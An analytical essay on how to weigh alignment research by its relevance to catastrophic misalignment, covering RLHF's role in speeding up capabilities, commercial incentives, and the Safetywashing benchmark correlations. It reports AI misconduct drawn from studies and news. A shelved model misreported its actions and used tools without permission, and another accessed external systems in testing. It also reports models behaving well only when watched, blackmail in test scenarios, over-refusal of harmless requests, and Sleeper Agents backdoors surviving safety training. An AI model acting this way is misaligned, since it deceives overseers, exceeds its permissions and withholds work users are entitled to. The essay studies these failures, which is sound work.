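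Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh use this variety to argue for a broader idea of AI safety that includes people who don't share the concern about existential risk. They say the usual division between near-term and long-term problems is too simple, since topics such as robustness and correctability matter for both. But they didn't estimate how much of the research would help with much more capable systems, and the most common topic is one of the furthest from catastrophic misalignment. The fourth most common type of risk, a lack of control enforcement, is more relevant. It includes the mismatch between an agent's goals and human preferences, and one of the most cited papers in this category describes using RLHF to make language models follow instructions.

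The review's sample is a poor guide to the present, because the search ended before most of the recent research on language models. The review also excluded papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, so it can't show how much help comes from academics who never mention safety.

Useful results also have to reach the people who need them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that the safety and ethics literatures were 83.1% insular. A small number of authors and papers connected the two, and removing even a few of them made the separation much worse. The study covers ethics, not robustness or control theory, so it doesn't measure Leech's overlap directly. But if two groups concerned about harm from AI have so little contact, alignment researchers may also have little contact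 with people who study noisy data.

Transformer reports a complaint from academics in natural language processing that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. If this is common, Leech was right that academics had already done some of the work, but it didn't save the newcomers any time. The relevance weight of such research depends partly on whether safety researchers read it, so they could raise that weight by reading more of it, even if no academics changed topic.

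Academics are now more interested in the subject but have less access to the most advanced models. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that AI safety was a "super, super hot topic" among students. But training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips, far beyond any university's means, and the companies keep their best models closed. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on state-of-the-art models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

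## The case for discounting commercially useful alignment work

Much of the alignment work inside AI companies also helps them sell their products. Some people think it should count for less as a result, for three reasons that are easy to confuse:

- Making a chatbot inoffensive is one use of alignment methods, and a company can succeed at it without solving the underlying problem.
- Companies would do commercially useful alignment work even if nobody feared a catastrophe.
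- Models that do what customers want earn more money, which pays for more powerful models and brings dangerous AI closer.

The point about inoffensive chatbots could justify a lower r, the relevance weight, for a lot of product work. If companies would do the work anyway, that affects who deserves credit for it, but not how much gets done. Work that brings dangerous AI closer does real harm, and its r could be negative.

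### Inoffensive chatbots

Christiano wrote in 2022 that alignment is distinct from its near-term applications, but he did not object to those applications. He thought that trying alignment methods on existing systems could motivate and ground empirical research, which might later help avoid an AI takeover. He worried that annoyingly inoffensive chatbots might cause a backlash against the whole field.

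Some of the eight-person chatbot team's work, such as choosing a rule about rude jokes, isn't alignment research. Finding out why the model still breaks the rule once in a thousand conversations might be alignment research, because a stronger model could break a more important rule for the same reason.

In *Existential AI Safety is NOT separate from near-term applications*, Casper agreed with Christiano's warning but emphasised the overlap between existential safety and near-term applications. He explained in the comments that by "separate" he meant "disjoint". He argued that self-driving cars can't go well without better methods for robustness and for handling anomalies, and that good recommender systems would have to work out what people truly want rather than what they seem to want. He also thought that laws against harmful uses of today's AI might make it harder to release riskier systems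 later, and that alignment researchers had made far more enemies by dismissing this sort of work than they ever would through inoffensive chatbots.

Christiano replied that he wanted people to judge his research by its purpose. He was working on mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model gives a normal-looking answer for an unusual reason. He had two dangers in mind: an AI that reports what a person would say instead of what is true, and an AI that behaves differently once it believes nobody is testing it. A self-driving car is unlikely to do either, so his project would seem a strange choice to anyone who wanted safer cars. That person should find out which failures matter most on the road and fix those.

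Casper answered that any misaligned model must do something bad on some set of inputs, so he struggled to think of a tool that could find hidden misalignment but not ordinary faults. Another participant suggested a lie detector for AI models. This wouldn't help with a car, because a car that drives badly isn't hiding an ability to drive well. Casper replied that the detector worked by comparing a model's internal states on contrasting inputs, a technique engineers could also use to look for other things. The participant then distinguished between making the technique more reliable in general, which would help carmakers too, and tailoring it to truthfulness, which would help only with systems that have some notion of truth. Both kinds of research could appear under the same project title, so the fact that a project has commercial uses is weak evidence about its relevance to catastrophic failure.

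### Credit and total effort

Suppose a donor pays five researchers to stop a company's models from cheating on programming tests, and the company would otherwise have hired four people for the same job. The donor should take credit for adding one researcher. But the headcount should include all five, with whatever r the work deserves, because leaving out the other four would make the problem look more neglected than it is.

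Adding up everyone's credit can give a total that is too low or too high. If two companies would each solve a problem only if the other didn't, neither makes a difference by solving it, so their credits add up to zero even though the problem gets solved. A commenter on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) gave an example of the opposite error, in which two people start a successful company that neither would have started alone. Each can claim credit for the whole company, so their credits add up to two companies.

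Christiano wrote that post to defend the research he did at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thinks companies would have adopted RLHF eventually. One reader concluded that his work was therefore "net-neutral" at best. Christiano replied that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. By the reader's logic, scaling up language models wouldn't have brought AGI any closer either, because someone else would have done it.

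If a grant brings a method forward by two years, the donor deserves credit for what other researchers learn from it in those two years, but not for the method's whole value. The donor should also ask what the company does with the money it saves. If the company had budgeted for four alignment researchers and hires four capabilities engineers instead, the grant has added one alignment researcher and four people making AI more powerful.

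### From RLHF to ChatGPT

Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) is part of a broader retrospective on the field, and one of its main examples is how alignment research led to ChatGPT. Ngo worked at DeepMind and then joined OpenAI in 2021, so he saw some of this himself. Combined with Christiano's account, the history goes roughly like this:

1. In 2017 Christiano and his colleagues at OpenAI used human feedback to train agents in simple simulated environments.
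2. Geoffrey Irving, who hoped to move on from RLHF to debate, built a larger team that applied it to language models. The team finished its first such project in 2019.
3. Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. Others then put it into production, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions.
4. John Schulman's team at OpenAI built WebGPT, which could browse the internet. One justification was that a model that can look things up will be more honest, and several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project.
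5. The developers of ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code and borrowed techniques from InstructGPT. One of the researchers described the result to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Ngo argues that someone with enough foresight who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same engineering. Someone who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time commented that they had told everyone involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was bad.

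The other leading companies took a similar path. Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which the team presented as alignment research. Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main model. In its first paper, Anthropic described building a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly". Ngo points out that Anthropic was inventing an assistant so as to have something to align, rather than making an existing one safer.

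People at these companies often said that someone else would build such systems if they didn't. But that would most likely have been a team at another company that was also worried about alignment and was making the same argument. Each team could say it had made no difference, even though together they had started a race.

### How much RLHF sped things up

Christiano guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI progress, though not the top 10, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argues that the work was worth it. Debate and similar proposals also need a model to learn from expensive human judgments, so someone had to get that working first. Building the simple method also let researchers study how it fails, instead of arguing about it in the abstract.

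Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment. He attributed most of its success to RLHF, which he called the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought ChatGPT's success had more to do with its ease of use and with the public not having noticed how much language models had improved. He expected OpenAI would have had similar success by training the model to imitate good conversations. He also thought Schulman would have built something like ChatGPT anyway. Habryka didn't find this reassuring, since Schulman was also motivated by safety.

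The evidence on imitation is mixed. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 without full RLHF and a later one with it, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed only modest differences. Then Microsoft released a Bing chatbot known as Sydney, apparently without RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". But another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it poorly, because it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. A third guessed that RLHF mostly prevents bad answers and does little to improve good ones. If so, preventing bad answers, which is the part of RLHF that most resembles alignment, may also be what made the product fit to sell.

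Ngo sides with Habryka. He cites OpenAI's finding that human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, as Beth Barnes pointed out to him, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please its raters.

Habryka and Christiano's disagreement narrowed when they put numbers on it. Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept that ChatGPT had added 2–5% to it. Christiano guessed that holding ChatGPT back would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks. Habryka expected the extra money to go disproportionately into AGI research, and he worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

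### What a lost week costs

A few weeks may sound trivial, but everyone working on alignment loses them. Suppose ten people spend three years on a method with r = 0.25, counting only its benefits to safety. They contribute 10 × 3 × 0.25 = 7.5 researcher-years. If their work also makes dangerous AI arrive a week sooner, and 300 effective researchers would have used that week, the field loses 300/52, or about 5.8 researcher-years. Subtracting the loss and dividing by the 30 years of work gives the project's net r:

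| AI arrives sooner by | Effective researchers who lose that time | Researcher-years lost | Net r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 30 | 0.6 | 0.23 |
| 1 week | 300 | 5.8 | 0.06 |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 6.9 | 0.02 |
| 12 weeks | 300 | 69 | −2.1 |

The sizes of the project and the field are invented, and the table leaves out other harms, such as more companies joining the race. Still, a useful project can have a strongly negative weight if it speeds up AI by a few months. The result also depends on when the lost weeks fall. Christiano notes that few people were doing anything to reduce AI risk in 2018, so losing a week then did little harm. He thinks losing a week shortly before dangerous AI arrives would do much more harm, because the great majority of useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are nearly dangerous.

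He also thinks that going faster early on means going slower later. If developers hold back, they leave an "overhang", a stock of easy improvements that someone can later make all at once. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and investment would have jumped more suddenly when they realised their mistake. He would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that would leave less room to scale up quickly. On this view, working on RLHF used up some weeks early on, when they mattered less, and may even have left more time near the end.

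Ngo finds this reasoning far too convenient. People used it to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. The most plausible limit left was the supply of chips. But AI has since attracted enormous amounts of capital, and several people who worried about overhangs now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through software alone. If it can, the chip supply wouldn't slow progress as they had expected.

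One reader thought Ngo had misunderstood the overhang argument, which is that progress at a given level of capability will be slower if developers reach that level earlier, because they will have less computing power. This could be true even if every milestone comes sooner. But another reader, who had once found the argument extremely convincing, now thought recent events were evidence against it. They didn't think delaying language models and agents by four years would have made later progress much faster. If the overhang argument is mostly wrong, the rows with 300 researchers are the better guide.

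### Whether "alignment research" still means something good

Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doesn't think anyone can reliably work out such large effects. He mainly objects that people could justify almost anything as good for alignment. They could argue that scaling up models would help RLHF research, which would help scalable oversight, which would help align a superintelligence. Someone who wanted to do prestigious capabilities work could always find a place in this chain. He compares such people to an investor who sees a bubble but plans to sell just before it bursts.

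Ngo had tried to save the distinction between alignment and capabilities research, for example by defining a spectrum between the two in 2024. In *What just happened?*, he gives up on the distinction as a rallying cry. He still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, and thinks most progress on it comes from people close to the field. But he no longer thinks any widely used definition picks out work that is reliably good. He would rather support people of high integrity who are trying to understand AI scientifically. For a headcount, this means a project's label is weak evidence of whether its r is even positive. Statistical tests might catch some capabilities work presented as safety, but they can't show what a method will lead to years later.

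Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano. He said he should change his own approach if those choices had made things worse, but he didn't think Ngo had shown that they had. Alignment progress will almost inevitably help companies sell AI, because many of a product's most visible faults are alignment failures. So it isn't enough to show that alignment work sped up AI, and its benefits have to be considered too. Marks thinks today's models could cause a lot of havoc and mostly don't. They also write out their reasoning in words that people can monitor. He gives some of the credit for this to the decision to build AI from language models, which Ngo blames for accelerating progress.

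Marks also defended starting with RLHF on scientific grounds. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and got good results, they couldn't have told whether the debate was helping or only the human ratings used in it. Ngo agreed that several things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of them to luck. He said nobody can reliably weigh the benefits against the harms, because that would require comparing what happened with imagined histories.

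Another participant, Lukas, told Ngo that most of the people he criticised had never denied that speeding up AI was a downside. They thought other benefits outweighed it, so to show that they were wrong, Ngo would have to say how large the downside was. Ngo answered that his case was about the number of rationalisations, not the amount of harm. Those rationalisations may be a good reason to distrust someone's estimate of r, but they don't make the true value negative.

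During the discussion, a reader pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's harshest critics, had praised a follow-up paper in which OpenAI's researchers predicted that their method would break down under too much optimisation, and then measured the breakdown. Ngo said this might move him slightly towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

If some work deserves a negative weight, then declining to do it is a contribution, though a headcount leaves it out. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, told Ngo that in early 2023 his group had discussed some clear ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to think. They decided not to write anything up and worked on theory instead. They got almost no credit for this, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

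### How far commercial incentives reach

Companies sometimes give up revenue over misalignment. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The company had planned to launch the model in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

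The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two ways, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety concerns. OpenAI planned to work instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

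This is good evidence that companies will do some alignment work for their own reasons. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra belong in the total, and their r is probably well above that of someone who filters rude jokes, since a stronger model that lies about its actions or exceeds its authority could be very dangerous. But both failures would also have annoyed customers. A business that pays an agent to fix its software wants to know whether the agent ran the tests, and doesn't want it sending files to an unapproved service.

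OpenAI also responded to a failure that no customer had experienced. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Fear of lawsuits, regulation or a real disaster can therefore make a company act before anyone complains. But OpenAI's staff had noticed the problem and could still stop the run.

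Customers can't put pressure on a company over failures that neither they nor the company can see. For example, a model might behave well as long as it expects people to catch it misbehaving. Customers would be happy with it, and the company would have no commercial reason to change it until the model had a chance to act differently, when it might be too late to stop it. A model that lied only when nobody could check would probably have done better than GPT-6.1 Astra on honesty tests.

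Customers may also prefer a wrong answer. RLHF rewards whatever looks good to raters, and if a flaw is too subtle for raters to notice, most buyers will miss it too. In Aschenbrenner's example of a model that designs its successor, customers would never see the design. If the design contained a mistake that made the successor slightly more likely to seek power, the successor might still sell well, especially if the same mistake made it better at pursuing long-term goals.

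Even a company that tests carefully can miss very rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 100 million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. At a billion tasks a day, the failure would happen about ten times a day. The company would soon fix the problem if each failure cost a customer some money, but not if the first one let the model escape human control.

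Competition may keep a company from waiting even when it knows about a risk. Marks thinks developers still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, with alignment a secondary concern. OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow down or stop. Such agreements would help because a company that stops alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

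Raemon, another commenter on *What just happened?*, concluded that people worried about catastrophe should leave the visible problems to the companies. When a company runs into one, it will have a reason to fix it and real examples to study, so solving it early gains little. The years before that would be better spent on problems that are hard to see or explain, even if most of that work leads nowhere. Someone replied that this assumes the world will pause until the visible problems are solved. A company might work on a problem but be unwilling to stop until it is fixed, and the solution could then come too late unless people had started on it early.

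## Tests for whether a project addresses catastrophic misalignment

Knowing that a company would fix some failures anyway doesn't tell a funder which projects have anything to do with catastrophe. People who sort projects mostly use one of four tests:

- Aim: is the researcher trying to make AI systems aligned?
- Path: can someone say how the result would lead to a prevented catastrophe?
- Survival: would the method still work on a model that is far more capable, or that is trying to deceive its developers?
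- Balance: does the work help safety more than it helps capabilities?

### The researcher's aim

A commenter on *Defining alignment research* proposed that research counts as alignment research "when your research goals are primarily about how to make AIs aligned". The commenter wanted to persuade people who design training runs for AGI to ask what would happen if their colleagues succeeded. A test based on aims suits that purpose because people usually say what their aims are, and researchers can judge their own motives more easily than the long-term effects of their work.

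Ngo replied with two awkward cases. The first is staff who train Anthropic's largest models, some of whom probably do it mainly so that people can study those models and make progress on alignment. By this definition they are alignment researchers, although they build the systems that others worry about. The second is people who just want to understand how neural networks work. The commenter called that basic science, neither alignment nor capabilities research, and hoped such people would switch to alignment.

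Ngo thought this made no sense for someone like Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Ngo believes Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone, but even after talking to him, he can't tell how much of Olah's motivation is alignment and how much is curiosity. Ngo also thinks that curiosity is one of the best predictors of who makes the important breakthroughs, and that a field which selects people for their beliefs splits into factions.

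Another participant considered Olah's work approximately irrelevant to alignment and attributed this to his motives. They would rather an interpretability team hired someone who cares about AI going well. So whether Olah is a counterexample depends on how useful his research is, a judgment the definition was meant to avoid. The commenter who proposed the definition agreed that funders should consider whether a proposal seems useful, whatever its author intends, and the same applies to counting how many people work on alignment.

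### A stated path to a prevented catastrophe

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, what its theory of change was, and whether it could backfire. A theory of change is an account of the steps from a piece of work to its intended effect. Writing one down lets others criticize its weakest step.

The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives such a path for iterative alignment, and it consists mostly of about ten assumptions. For example, progress has to be fairly smooth, it has to be hard for a model to deceive people on its first attempt, and the model's concepts have to be roughly human. If ten independent assumptions each had an 80% chance of being true, there would be only an 11% chance that all ten were true. This is a rough guide, because the method might still work if one or two were false, but it shows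 why having a path is a matter of degree.

Anyone good at telling stories can pass the test too easily. Ngo later made this complaint about the chain of reasons from scaling up models to aligning a superintelligence. Some of the best science would also have failed the test, because the scientists couldn't have said in advance where their work would lead. *Defining alignment research* mentions the physicists who studied the motions of the stars and ended up with laws for objects on Earth, and Darwin, whose work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life.

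A stricter test requires a project to address a recognised core problem. *Orthodox Problems*, a page on the Shallow Review's website, lists 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, and 6 that address the tendency of goal-directed systems to resist correction. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* says evaluations address none of the core problems, calling them "a barometer for risk". The test would therefore exclude evaluations, even if one helped prevent a catastrophe by leading a regulator to stop a dangerous model.

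### Survival in a stronger model

The systems that could cause a catastrophe will probably be more capable than the ones researchers can test, so one useful test is whether a method depends on the model being weak or cooperative. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares techniques by the ways they could fail. RLHF, a variant in which an AI does the rating, and weak-to-strong generalisation share almost all their failure modes, so using all three may add little protection. Two more ambitious proposals have the fewest failure modes, at least in theory, but they would reduce performance so much that companies are unlikely to adopt them.

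A method that nobody will use can therefore pass. Methods that fail on their own might also work together. The same comparison suggests that combining debate with representation engineering, which reads and alters a model's internal states, would avoid almost every failure mode if the two are compatible.

The test also undervalues methods that only need to work for a while. A chain-of-thought monitor may serve its purpose if it keeps the first automated alignment researchers honest, even if later models learn to plan without writing their plans down.

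### Safety relative to capabilities

Many people ask whether a project does more to make AI safer or to bring dangerous AI closer, because research that does both may leave people no better off. This test can mislead even when both effects are easy to see. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes agents that explain their reasoning in a form people can read, but run more slowly as a result. Making them faster would improve their capabilities without making those agents any safer. But it may still do a lot for safety overall, because developers would have less reason to choose an unreadable design.

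Better understanding also tends to help with both alignment and capabilities. Ngo expects that techniques for extracting a model's knowledge will help AI systems use knowledge they can't currently express, such as whatever DeepMind's AlphaFold has learned about protein folding. Even MIRI kept its agent foundations research secret because its staff thought it could advance capabilities.

### Ngo's two axes

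Ngo thinks it is hard to classify research as alignment or capabilities partly because those terms mainly describe AIs. Machine learning researchers used to judge a model by the task they had trained it on. Large language models improve at many tasks roughly in parallel, so it makes sense to call a model more or less capable in general. If a model pursues its own goals across those tasks, one can also ask how well those goals match human values. Research has no such goals, and the same result can make models both more capable and more aligned. People who fear different failures will also disagree about which of a result's effects are good.

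*Defining alignment research* classifies research by the kind of work it is, not by its predicted effects. One axis runs from the average case to the worst case. Most machine learning research improves how a model usually performs, whereas alignment researchers mainly want to prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mostly when the model predicts that nobody will notice. Ngo compares this to cybersecurity, where every software engineer would ideally write secure code, but this rarely happens unless security is some team's main priority.

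The other axis runs from outward behaviour to internal cognition. Behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner studied how animals responded to rewards and punishments, and thought science couldn't study mental states. Behaviourism couldn't explain much of what animals do in the wild or how people generalise in language, and psychologists eventually went back to studying the mind as well. Ngo thinks machine learning is now about where psychology was in the 1950s. This matters for alignment because a model whose goals match its developers' and a model that behaves well only because it predicts a test can produce the same output.

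He adds engineering, which tries to make things work without necessarily explaining them, and an intermediate "pessimistic" case. This gives nine cells:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

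Ngo calls research near the bottom right of the grid alignment research and research near the top left capabilities research. He admits that the placements are subjective. For example, he puts adversarial robustness under engineering, despite a lot of rigorous science on it, because the best defences are still fairly hacky. The grid also doesn't measure whether a project could work. The commenter who preferred to judge aims said that moving people from scalable oversight to agent foundations might even do harm. Ngo agreed that feasibility should count too.

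A longer reply to the post recasts his axes and adds two more:

- Gears-level or surface-level: does the research explain a mechanism, or only record a trend? Someone can look inside a model and still learn only that changing some parameter improves performance.
- Robust or fragile: does the method have to work every time, or can people repair it after each failure? The reply prefers this to "worst case versus average case" because it isn't clear what one is averaging over, and rare failures can have systematic causes.
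- Two-body or one-body: does the research cover the people as well as the AI? People are themselves confused about what they want, so a theory of the machine alone would be incomplete.
- Precise or vague: does the research produce mathematical statements, preferably quantitative ones?

Surface-level and fragile methods are often enough to make AI more capable, but they are unlikely to be enough to align it. This is a reason to prefer deeper, more robust methods, even though any good research can also help capabilities.

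### Measuring the balance

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, carried out the first broad statistical test of whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability. They distrusted verbal arguments like the ones above, having found equally plausible ones on both sides of most topics. Their method had four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
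2. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most. It captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as a general capabilities score.
4. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The resulting Spearman correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

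In symbols, the capabilities score of model i is

c_i = Σ_j (w_j × z_ij)

where z_ij is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is that benchmark's weight. The capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In these results for chat models, a higher score always means a safer model:

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
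|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| HaluEval | Recognising made-up claims | 57% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to extract harmful content | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −50% |
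| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a company could improve those scores just by training a bigger model. Whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend on the metric. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which adds a second term to the calibration error. For a model that always gives the same confidence and is right a fraction p of the time, the second term is p(1 − p). A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time therefore has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. If both figures rise to 95%, the calibration error is still zero, but the Brier score improves to 0.05. Across chat models, the Brier score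 correlated with accuracy at 95.5%, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues infer that if a benchmark really captures a safety property and tracks capability closely, the property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers should work on something else. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't prove that the underlying problem is unimportant, because a benchmark may not measure that problem. MT-Bench, for example, grades conversations and can't reveal whether a model is hiding its aims. Ren and colleagues accept that if the failures people worry about persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. A problem can also shrink as models improve, but too slowly to offset the higher stakes.

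The argument is weakest for scalable oversight, which Ren and colleagues regard as mostly capabilities work under another name. One of their two examples is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which scores correlate with capability at 78%. Researchers use such questions to test whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. A stronger model naturally answers more of them correctly, but that doesn't show whether its supervisors can tell when it is wrong.

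A low correlation also proves little, as Ren and colleagues point out. A benchmark that scored models at random would have a correlation near zero.

### What later studies found

Later studies supported the warning about factual accuracy. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models in situations that rewarded a false statement, then asked them neutral questions about the same subject to find out what they believed, and counted a statement that contradicted those beliefs as a lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

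The relationship between safety and capability varies a lot between benchmarks. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack.

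Some of these relationships may be artefacts of small samples. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety in 21 models. The correlation weakened to −0.16 in an expanded sample of 40, though the data were also consistent with no change in the true value. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 in seven models, disappeared in a sample of 18. Correlations based on 26 models also deserve some caution.

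Safety benchmarks that don't track capability may not all measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared several benchmarks that had passed the *Safetywashing* test and found that most barely correlated with one another, apart from the three on jailbreaks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that refused more dangerous requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A developer can therefore raise a safety score by making a model more cautious about everything. On one benchmark that Wang and colleagues examined, a model that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models.

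None of these correlations measures relevance to catastrophe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore severity. On these benchmarks, a model can lose the same single point for telling a rude joke as for helping with a weapon.

### Four projects compared

The tests are easier to compare when applied to the same projects. Suppose one team tunes a chatbot to be harmless, another builds a tool that detects deception from a model's internal states, a third writes a benchmark for factual errors, and a fourth develops a mathematical theory of agents. The table's last column gives each project's place on Ngo's grid. Ngo placed RLHF, mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations himself, but not the benchmark, which would most naturally go under average-case behaviour.

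| Project | Aim | Path | Survival | Balance | Ngo's grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness tuning | Depends on the team | Weak | Fails | Passes | Engineering, pessimistic case |
| Deception detector | Usually passes | Passes | Uncertain | Probably passes | Cognition, pessimistic case |
| Benchmark for factual errors | Depends on the team | Weak | Fails | Fails | Behaviour, average case |
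| Theory of agents | Usually passes | Long and indirect | Passes if it applies to real systems | Unknown | Cognition, worst case |

The factual benchmark gets the most consistent verdicts. A deceptive model could get full marks because it may know the right answers, and ordinary progress will raise the scores anyway. The team may sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, but that counts only under the aim test. A modest design change would make the benchmark do much better on these tests. If it tested whether models say what they believe, as MASK does, it would measure something that more computing power doesn't seem to fix.

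The deception detector does well on most tests. *Pragmatic interpretability*, an entry on the Shallow Review's website, describes a short path for such tools, in which researchers use them to monitor models for hidden goals. It is less clear that the detector would keep working on stronger models, because researchers can check it only against lies they already know about, and a stronger model might represent deception differently. Ngo notes that interpretability techniques can draw more capable behaviour out of a model, so the detector probably, but not certainly, helps safety more than capabilities.

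Harmlessness tuning passes the balance test because it clearly favours safety over capabilities. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that safety training restored the safety of models trained to reason step by step, but made them worse at reasoning. However, harmlessness tuning inherits RLHF's failure modes and depends on the many assumptions behind iterative alignment. It could still do nothing about a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

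By contrast, the theory could apply to an agent of any strength, but someone else has to turn it into a method. One agent foundations researcher, commenting on the *shallow review of technical ai safety 2024*, objected to its listing their project as targeting a particular core problem. They wanted to clarify the problems by formalising them, so that other people could solve, postpone or avoid them. There is no benchmark for this kind of progress, and MIRI's secrecy suggests that it might also help capabilities.

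How harmlessness tuning is judged affects the headcount most, because so many people do similar work. If 200 of the 500 or more FTEs in iterative alignment were doing harmlessness tuning, an r of 0.1 would make them equivalent to 20 researchers working directly on the problem, and an r of 0.5 would make them equivalent to 100. Someone who relies on the balance test might choose 0.5, while someone who relies on the survival test might think even 0.1 is too generous. Combining the tests doesn't resolve this, because requiring a clear pass on all four would exclude every project in the table, while requiring a pass on only one would include even the factual benchmark, provided it was well intentioned.

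## What experiments show about safety training on current models

Whether harmlessness tuning should get an r of 0.1 or 0.5 depends partly on whether it removes a bad tendency or only suppresses it in the situations that come up in training. Researchers can test this on current models by safety-training a model in one kind of situation and observing what it does in another. They can't run this test on a superhuman system, but if a method's effects don't even carry over from conversation to programming, there is little reason to expect them to carry over to a much more capable model.

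### Planted misbehaviour

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and his colleagues trained models to misbehave on cue. Some models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and the planted behaviour survived. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their developers. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise the real cue more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

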